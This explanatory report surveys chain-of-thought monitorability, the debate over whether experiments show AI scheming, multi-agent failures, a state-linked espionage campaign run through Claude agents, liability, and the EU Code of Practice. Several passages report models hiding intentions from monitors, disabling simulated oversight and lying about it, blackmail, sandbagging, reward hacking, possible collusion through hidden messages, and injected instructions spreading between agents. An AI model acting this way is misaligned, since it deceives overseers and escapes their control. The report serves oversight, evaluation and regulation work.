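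This is less damaging than it sounds, because choosing an answer that someone has already suggested takes no reasoning, so a model need not write about it. METR (2025) separated the easy clues from those that a model could use only by working through them in writing. With the harder clues, an automatic monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model had used them. If this holds generally, chains of thought are a poor record of small influences but a fairly good record of the complicated plans that most of the serious dangers require.

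That advantage could disappear as models change. A more capable model may do internally what an earlier one had to write down. Training can also make the text less informative. Summerfield and colleagues report that when researchers penalised models for reasoning that revealed a hack, the models learned to leave their intentions out of the text. They add that the link between the text and a model's actual computation is disputed. Developers therefore have a reason not to train directly on the text they monitor, even when it is alarming. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language was much milder, but it also shaped the text for the reader's benefit.

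Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a reader can detect such problems from a model's chain of thought. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated the long-term viability of this oversight as an open question, so a regulator can't assume that a check that works on one model will work on its successors. Developers can also record an agent's actions, such as the files it changes and the services it contacts, and those records don't depend on what the model writes about them.

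### The dispute over scheming

Many researchers see these findings as early signs of scheming, or pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Summerfield and his co-authors, all at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the evidence published by mid-2025 can't support that conclusion. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who had raised the animals reported feats such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and that much of the rest was repetition to get food.

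Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a story about GPT-4. Many reports in 2023 said that the model had hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser for the model, and the full instructions are not public. The reviewers also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one experiment, a model gave wrong answers on purpose after being told to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

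The reviewers' strongest objection concerns the test scenarios. Researchers typically tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and leave an unethical act as the obvious way to succeed. In a well-known case, a model blackmailed a fictional employee over an affair after the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown order sounds menacing, so the reviewers suggest testing the same conflict with an innocent subject. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the experiment has measured how models handle contradictory instructions.

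They also criticise language that credits models with wanting, pretending or knowing. A model's ability to tell test conversations from ordinary ones doesn't show that it knows it is being tested at that moment, just as a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't know where its own computer is. This is a fair point about the sorting experiments, but o3's remarks during its own tests are harder to dismiss this way.

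Defenders of the experiments have a good answer to part of the criticism. Many of the studies were meant to show that a behaviour is possible, and one artificial case is enough for that. In one experiment, a model concealed an illegal insider trade from its manager, and the researchers said explicitly that they drew no conclusion about how often this would happen in practice. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know what a model can do under pressure as well as what it usually does. The criticism is stronger when someone cites these experiments as evidence that models are already scheming.

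The objection about contrived stories also doesn't apply to METR's findings on reward hacking. The models were doing ordinary programming and research tasks, nobody told them to succeed at all costs, and the designers had tried to prevent cheating. But cheating on a test is far from having a lasting hidden goal, and training rewards can explain the cheating without one. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use control conditions, report counts instead of selected examples, and state clearly in advance what would qualify as evidence. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

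The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is similarly cautious. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of their actions, but add that such models usually fail in basic ways or get caught. They define deception and awareness by a system's outputs and effects, without assuming anything about its experience, and judge the evidence insufficient to say whether today's behaviour will lead to a loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a later study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

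## 2025 to early 2026: many agents working together

A single agent takes one step at a time and can only use what fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In 2025, companies began splitting a single request among several agents to get around both limits. The agents can run at the same time, and each has its own context window. But they depend on one another's work, so they can fail in ways a single agent can't.

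### Four ways to arrange agents

In the accounting example, a lead agent divided the work among four others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product with this design, which answers research questions by searching the web and a user's files:

1. A lead agent reads the question, plans the research and saves the plan separately, because its context window holds 200,000 tokens and loses anything beyond that.
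2. It creates sub-agents, usually three to five at once. Each one gets an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
3. The sub-agents search in parallel. Each can read a great deal and return only a short summary.
4. The lead agent combines the summaries and decides whether to send out more sub-agents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

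The result depends heavily on the second step. When the lead agent's only instruction to its sub-agents was to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also created 50 sub-agents for simple questions, until Anthropic added rules to the instructions on how many to use. The lead agent waits for every sub-agent in a batch to finish, so it can't redirect one that has gone off course.

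In a fixed pipeline, a programmer decides the order of work in advance. One agent might read an invoice, a second match it to an order and a third approve the payment. A pipeline is easy to audit because it is clear which stage did what, but each stage builds on the previous one's errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

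A third design has several agents work on the same task separately. A program then takes the most common answer, as DeepSeek did when it raised R1-Zero's mathematics score by voting. Because the agents don't communicate, they can't mislead or help one another.

Peer agents, by contrast, have no agent in charge. They read and criticise each other's answers, then revise their own over several rounds. If every agent can write to every other, four agents form 6 pairs and ten form 45, so the number of messages grows quickly. Both good and bad arguments can spread this way. In another of the forecasting cases, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

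### More agents or more computing?

Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its members and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

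The team also used far more computing. According to Anthropic, its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more inference compute on a question, which a team is a convenient way to do. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published neither of the two scores behind the 90.2%.

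Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated the two explanations by giving every design the same computing budget, tools and instructions. The 2026 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task, in 260 combinations. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: sub-agents under a lead agent, peers, a hybrid of those two, and agents that worked independently. In the independent design, a program joined the agents' outputs without a vote, so its poor results are not evidence against voting.

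| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

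Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Records of individual runs help explain why the effect varied so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, without waiting for the others. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that all of them could already see. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents left fewer tokens for planning.

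Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the software-repair and command-line tests. It fit the office tasks badly, because one kind of team still improved on a baseline of 63%. The study used only six benchmarks, and the effect behind the rule is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The researchers' full formula picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better for choosing a design than for predicting how well that design will work.

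### How errors grow in a team

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams under a lead agent. The amplification figure estimates, from the text of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by finished tasks, the failure rate rose from 53.4% for single agents to 63.0% for independent ones, a factor of about 1.2. The amplification figure also didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements. A regulator who took it as a failure rate would badly overestimate the danger of adding agents.

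| Design | Average success | Average turns per task | Estimated amplification of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent with sub-agents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Lead agent plus peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from teams of up to four agents that six agents would need about 69 turns and ten would need about 157. In a separate trial with up to nine agents, a weaker Google model did best with seven, while a stronger one did best with fewer when its agents worked as peers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

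Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at the failures themselves. Experts went through 150 records of teams at work and sorted what went wrong into 14 types, and the full collection covers 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. The types fall into three groups:

- Faults in the system's design, such as agents that ignore the task's specification, repeat steps or lose the history of the conversation.
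- Faults between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring what another agent has contributed.
- Faults in checking, when nobody verifies the result properly before the team stops.

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are out of date because the systems ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. A list of failures also can't show that a single agent would have avoided them. The failure types have stayed more useful than the rates, and both Kim and colleagues and the forecasting study use them to classify the failures they observed. When Cemri and colleagues added another check of the finished work to one of the systems, that system succeeded more often.

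### What checking changes

If nobody corrects mistakes, a task of 20 steps that each go right 95% of the time succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Dividing the steps among five agents doesn't improve this figure, because the same 20 steps still have to go right. If each of the four handovers between agents also goes right 95% of the time, the probability drops to 0.95²⁴, or about 29%.

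A check helps more when it comes early. Suppose a checker always recognises faulty work and never rejects good work, and the agent may then redo the faulty part once:

| Where the check comes | Chance of a correct result | Average number of steps redone |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 36% | 0 |
| Once, after step 20 | 59% | 13 |
| After every four steps | 84% | 4 |
| After every four steps, but the checker misses half of the faults | 56% | 2 |

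Checking after every four steps limits how much work depends on a mistake, so it achieves more than a final check and less work has to be repeated. The last row is closer to what happens when one model checks another. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams that reviewed each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors on average, a useful reduction but far smaller than a perfect checker would achieve.

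One reason is that the checker is often a copy of the model that made the mistake, so it has the same gaps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.

Shared mistakes also make a vote misleading. Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and only about 1% of unanimous votes are wrong. Now suppose all five give the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions, and on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each agent still averages 70%, but the majority is right only 79% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 80%. About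 a third of unanimous votes are now wrong. A person who saw five agents agree would feel sure of the answer, but with much less reason than if all their mistakes were independent.

There is little evidence so far that mixing different models keeps agents from making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than comparable teams of only strong models. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attributed mostly to the stronger model in each team. However, the trial measured overall success, and a company might accept a somewhat lower score if its agents made fewer mistakes in common.

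### Risks that arise between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Conflict arises when their goals differ and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Reid and colleagues study the narrower case in which one organisation controls all the agents, and find that serious failures remain.

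Miscoordination is the easiest of the three to demonstrate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. In a simulation that paired the two, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes (77.5%). Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the failure rate does not estimate what would happen on a real road, but the experiment does show that two agents can fail together even when each follows its own rules.

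Two manufacturers' purchasing agents could come into conflict if a component became scarce. Each would buy early in case the other did, and both firms would pay more for parts they didn't yet need. A milder conflict could occur inside one firm if the sales agent aimed to increase orders and the warehouse agent aimed to reduce stock. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations in which language models escalated military crises or handled shared resources badly, but serious conflict between such agents outside the laboratory was still conjecture when they wrote.

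Pricing algorithms much simpler than language models appear to have raised petrol prices in Germany without any agreement between the stations' owners, which is a precedent for collusion between AI agents. Researchers have also shown in the laboratory that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Because of these two findings, some people fear that an agent might secretly cooperate with the agent meant to monitor it. This remains a conjecture, but it matters for any safety plan in which one copy of a model supervises another.

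Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents also pursue their own side's interests more effectively.

Other dangers don't depend on the agents' goals. An error can gain credibility as it passes from agent to agent, as it did in the forecasting pipeline. Malicious instructions can spread in a similar way. Suppose a supplier's email to the shop in the accounting example contains a hidden sentence addressed to AI agents. If the agent that reads the email treats the sentence as a command and repeats it in its report, the lead agent may pass it on to agents that never saw the email and have access to the bank account. Laboratory studies of networks of language-model agents have shown attacks spreading this way. Agents that trust messages from other agents more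 than text from the internet would be especially vulnerable.

Fast systems that react to one another can also become unstable. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs responded to each other's sales too quickly for anyone to step in. It is uncertain whether groups of language-model agents would show similar instability, since they are slower than trading programs but can act in many more ways.

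### Why testing each agent is not enough

In the driving experiment, each of the specially trained models would have passed a test on its own country's rules, and the failure appeared only when the models interacted. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, and that testing each one alone can't show whether the group is safe.

Testing combinations of agents quickly becomes impractical. An organisation with 50 different agents has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even before varying the tasks or the order of messages. Anthropic also found that minor edits to its lead agent changed the behaviour of sub-agents in ways it couldn't predict, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

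Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing in stages. An organisation would start with simulations, then run the agents where mistakes do little harm, and widen their access only as evidence builds up. It would also compare the team of agents with the process it replaces and have people try to make the team fail. This is ordinary good practice for complicated systems, and it suits a firm that can observe all its agents. It works less well when a firm's agents meet strangers' agents on the internet, which Reid and colleagues don't discuss. Hammond and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out how closely simulations match real use. That question became more pressing in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation.

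Some of these risks would exist without AI teams, since companies already connect programs that pass errors to one another. A second agent can also make a system safer by catching what the first one missed. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely omit such benefits, so their catalogue can't show whether a team is more dangerous on balance than a single agent doing the same job.

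### An espionage campaign with a team of agents

In the clearest early case of harm from a multi-agent scaffold, the agents did roughly what their operators wanted, with no failure of coordination. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

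People chose the targets and built the scaffold, in which a lead program split the work among Claude sub-agents. The agents explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and documented what they had done. People approved the important transitions, such as moving from exploring a system to breaking into it, and the final choice of data to take. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

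In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the agents worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. If all 30 targets had gone through the whole process, with four to six decisions of two to twenty minutes each, the decisions would have taken between 4 and 60 hours of human attention, not counting the time spent preparing the scaffold. The agents save people so much time because attacking many organisations, like the financial analysis in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, divides into parts that don't depend on one another, which suits a team of agents.

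A provider that examined only single requests would have been much less likely to recognise the campaign, because the operators misled the model about the purpose of the work and each sub-agent got a task that looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained pattern of activity. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and informing affected organisations.

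Some of Anthropic's claims warrant caution. The company doesn't explain how it calculated the 80–90% figure, which could be a share of commands, hours or something else. The published account names no victims and includes no technical traces that outside investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic's evidence for attributing the campaign to China isn't public either. A day after publication, the company corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected speed proves less than Anthropic suggests. Simple scanning programs have long worked faster than any person, so the speed shows that the process was automatic but not how much the model decided.

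The Claude agents often overstated their findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check their claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The new element was a scaffold that let a general-purpose model use them for hours at a time, and a less experienced group could in principle build one too.

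Anthropic calls this the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, but human operators picked every target and approved every major step. The attack is better evidence that agents can multiply the work of a skilled team than that they can replace one. That is still worrying for regulators, because the number of skilled people had been one of the limits on how many organisations an attacker could target at once.

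### Who is responsible when several firms are involved

Responsibility for GTG-1002 lies first with the people who ran it, but responsibility for an accident is harder to assign. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software firm builds an accounting agent on it, and a shop connects the agent to its live sales database. The agent then deletes a month of records while removing duplicates.

Each firm can blame another. The laboratory can say that it never recommended the model for unsupervised deletion. The software firm can say that the model misread a clear instruction, and that it advised customers in its manual to connect a copy of the database first. The shop can say that it bought a finished product and could not test the model inside. The loss required a mistake by the model, a tool that deleted records without confirmation, and access to the live data, so any one of the three firms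 could have prevented it.

The evidence is also scattered. The laboratory may have the model's inputs and outputs, the software firm may have the record of commands, and the shop may have the list of permissions. If the laboratory has updated the model since that night, it may be impossible to reproduce the mistake.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each have private information and their own principal, the person or organisation they act for. Some of the failures it describes are not in the list by Cemri and colleagues, whose systems shared a workspace. For example, an agent may never discover that another one has the ability it needs. If the shop's agent and a supplier's agent misunderstand each other and order a thousand tills, each agent's own records may show that it behaved acceptably.

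EU law covers parts of this problem. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document what the model can and can't do for firms that build on it. That helps the software firm choose a suitable model, but it doesn't determine who pays. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the full loss from any one of several liable companies. It would help a private customer whose family photographs an agent destroyed, but not the shop, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. The shop would have to rely on its contracts and national law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

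Hammond and colleagues call for work on legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused, and suggest learning from financial regulators, who already deal with the combined effects of many automated traders. They also want new kinds of documentation and shared infrastructure for agents. This infrastructure might include an identifier that links every agent to the person or firm it acts for. The identifier would show whom to ask after an accident, but someone running a campaign like GTG-1002 would leave it out or steal one.

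A legislature could make the deploying firm liable for everything, because the firm decides what the agent can access. This would be simple for the injured party and would encourage firms to limit access. But a small shop can't repair a faulty model, and a laboratory that never paid for such accidents would have less reason to prevent them. If the laboratory were liable for everything instead, it would be responsible for its customers' choices even though it can't see which databases they connect. Shared liability gives everyone a reason to be careful, but it leads to long disputes about how much each party owes.

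All of these rules depend on being able to reconstruct what happened. A sensible first step would therefore be to require firms to keep compatible records of each agent's instructions, actions and permissions, which legislators could do before they agree on who should pay. The records would contain business secrets and personal data, so legislators would also have to decide who may read them and how long firms must keep them.

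## July 2025 to early 2026: the risks regulators wrote down

When an agent deletes a shop's records, the laboratory, the software firm and the shop may share the blame, but the EU's most detailed rules on AI risk apply only to the laboratory. In July 2025, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* set out how a provider can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the European Commission. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess and describes how to test for them.

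The Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with those duties.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, gives the definitions in an appendix:

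- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** A model could enable an attack or an accident, either by making weapons accessible to more people or by increasing the damage they can do.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model that improves AI systems on its own.
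- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software, writing code that exploits them, or letting an attacker pursue many targets at once.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Of the four risks, only loss of control can begin without anyone intending harm or mishandling dangerous materials. The other three mostly concern what a person could do with the model's help, which was also the main worry when lawmakers wrote the AI Act.

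Besides these four, a signatory must list other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the appendix include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. One of these other risks counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. For example, a fault that made thousands of firms' agents delete records in the same week might qualify if older models didn't have it, but the loss of one shop's records would not.

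A provider has to assess the four named risks whatever it thinks of them, but it has a good deal of discretion over the rest.

### What a model can do, tends to do and has access to

The provider looks at three kinds of source to work out how a risk might arise. The chapter lists 14 capabilities (things a model can do), 10 propensities (things it tends to do), and 13 "affordances" and other circumstances, such as the tools people connect to a model, how many people use it and how closely anyone watches it.

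The accident with the shop's records happened only because the model had the capability to write a command that deletes data, it had a propensity to go ahead without asking, and somebody had given it access to the live database. A provider can measure the capability before release, and can measure the propensity with less confidence, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The provider often can't control the access, because its customers decide that later.

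The three lists include many of the findings of early 2025. The capabilities include evading human oversight and detecting when an evaluation is taking place. The propensities include colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. All three lists are open-ended, and an entry is a reason to investigate rather than a finding that a model is dangerous. Long-term planning, for instance, is what makes an agent useful.

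### The provisions on agents

The chapter has no separate part on agents. The European Commission instead gives examples of provisions that cover a model's autonomy and its use in agents:

| Provision | Subject | What it requires of a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Ability to operate autonomously | Consider it as a possible source of risk |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Long-term planning, forecasting and strategy | The same |
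| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems | The same |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | Level of human oversight | The same |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI systems | The same |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation | Test the model with scaffolds, tools and computing like those that users will have |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for making groups of agents safer | Nothing specific, because these are examples of possible safeguards |

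The first five entries are factors for a provider to consider. They set no limit on a model's autonomy or the number of tools it may have, and no minimum for how often a person must check its work. A provider that considered all five and concluded that none mattered would still have to defend that conclusion to the AI Office.

Appendix 3.2 is the most demanding of the seven. Evaluators must use techniques that are at least state of the art to elicit a model's capabilities, and must reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming. The appendix mentions varying the inference compute, scaffold, tools and rate limits, as well as further training and better prompts. At a minimum, evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match how the provider expects people to use the model, including any scaffolds it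 knows customers already run with similar models, unless it can rule out the same use for the new one.

This addresses the complaint that testing a reasoning model in a chat window reveals little about what it can do as an agent. But the second standard depends partly on what the provider knows. A provider that pays little attention to its customers' scaffolds has to reproduce fewer of them, although its duty to monitor the model after release should limit how many it can overlook.

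A provider can also set a level of inference compute that triggers further, lighter tests after the first assessment. The provider must update its report to the AI Office if more inference compute or new tools materially change what the model can do, and that change undermines the provider's reasons for calling the model's risks acceptable. The chapter therefore covers changes that the training-compute threshold doesn't measure, but only for models that already count as having systemic risk.

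Measure 5.1 is much weaker on agents. Its seventh point suggests model identifiers, special communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools, all of which could help investigators work out which agent did what. A provider can leave out all three if its other safeguards are adequate.

### Testing a model that others will run as a team

Suppose a laboratory is about to sell access to a new reasoning model. It does not plan to build a multi-agent scaffold itself, but it knows customers run its previous model as a lead agent with four workers.

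It begins with scenarios of cyber offence and loss of control. In the cyber offence scenario, a criminal group divides an intrusion among agents so that each task looks harmless, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. In the loss of control scenario, a lead agent that is short of time tells its workers to switch off a log that slows them down, and nobody is there to object.

The laboratory then needs a threshold beyond which the model is too dangerous to release without further protection. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For example, the next tier for cyber offence might be breaking into 20 of 100 simulated company networks, using as much computing power as a well-funded criminal group could afford. The laboratory also needs a safety margin, so it might decide to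 act when the model can break into 15.

| Test set-up (invented results) | Networks broken into, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt per network | 4 |
| One agent, up to ten attempts | 11 |
| Lead agent with four workers, one attempt | 9 |
| Lead agent with four workers, up to ten attempts | 23 |

If the laboratory had tested only single agents, it would have cleared the model. With only 100 networks, a score of 11 is compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 19%, so the true rate could be close to 20% even when the score looks comfortably below it.

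The laboratory should also find out why the team did better. A team may use about four times as many tokens as a single agent, so ten attempts by the team would use roughly as many tokens as forty by one agent. If one agent also breaks into 23 networks in forty attempts, the extra computing explains the result. A ban on multi-agent use would then protect nobody, and limiting how much computing each customer can use would be more effective. If the single agent still breaks into only 11, the division of labour matters, and the laboratory has a reason to look for coordinated patterns across requests.

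To assess loss of control, evaluators would watch how the team behaves. They might check whether a worker objects when told to disable the log, whether the lead agent reports what happened, and whether any agent writes that it may be in a test. The chapter requires evaluators to have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. Qualified outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the new model is no riskier than one the laboratory has already shown to be safe, or the laboratory has searched early and found nobody suitable.

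The model has reached the tier with 23 networks, so the laboratory can't release it until further measures make the risk acceptable. It could offer agent access only to vetted customers, limit how many copies one customer may run, or monitor related requests together. It would then have people try to defeat those measures, and assess the risk again.

A laboratory normally sends the AI Office a report by the day it releases a model. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards, explains how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples can help officials spot an agent that failed only because of a software error. For its most capable models, the laboratory updates the report at least every six months unless an exception applies.

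METR (2025) published a template for the framework such a laboratory might adopt, based mainly on the Code, with blank sections for the company's own details. The template helps with the procedure, but the laboratory still has to choose the number 20 itself. Another company could choose 40 for the same test and release a similar model. The chapter requires both companies to justify their choice and relies on the AI Office to notice the difference.

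If something goes wrong after release, signatories must report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
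| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and they apply even if the provider only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The security rules treat AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies. They call for sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can access.

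### How the wording changed

The final text followed three drafts, which Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks, and by July 2025 the list had four.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
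|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | The same, but with automated AI research as part of "loss of human oversight" | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
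| Autonomy and tools | Autonomy as a capability; access to tools, including other models | Adds access to computing power and physical systems | Adds the ability to use tools, including operating a computer, as a capability |
| Other AI systems | Collusion | Adds failed coordination, conflict and interactions | Keeps all four |
| Elicitation | Further training, prompts, scaffolds, and budgets for computing and engineering | Adds matching the skill of people who might misuse the model, and a target for staff time | Adds inference compute, rate limits and known customer scaffolds; drops the target |

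The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared the day before OpenAI presented o3. It listed six kinds of safeguard, none of which dealt with groups of agents or a model's written reasoning. The final version gives examples of safeguards for both, and suggests removing training data that might teach a model to write misleading chains of thought. This change followed the spread of reasoning models and agents in the first half of 2025, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused it.

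In other ways the early drafts were stricter. Under the November text, providers were to test a model both in the systems where they expected people to use it and in a system that brought out its greatest potential for harm. The July text replaced the second test with a standard based on what a relevant misuser could do. The new standard is easier to apply, because nobody can be sure of having found the worst possible scaffold, but it depends on the provider's guess about who the misusers are.

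In December the drafters also proposed that providers which only licensed their models to other firms, or only released the weights, should use their licence terms to require deployers to test the model inside a representative system. The final chapter omits this duty and leaves the provider to reproduce its customers' scaffolds as far as it knows them. For the accounting agent, this moved the work from the software firm to the laboratory. The laboratory knows the model, and a small software firm could hardly have tested for biological weapons risks anyway. But the software firm knows the scaffold and would have known about the live database.

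The December draft also had numerical targets. For the most severe risks, engineers would spend 75% as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest non-safety project. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such targets in favour of stronger reporting. Hours are a crude measure, and a company could fill them with unproductive work, but an official can check them much more easily than the claim that an evaluation was "state-of-the-art".

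All three drafts mentioned that models used in agents might one day need extra measures, but the final chapter contains no separate set of measures for them.

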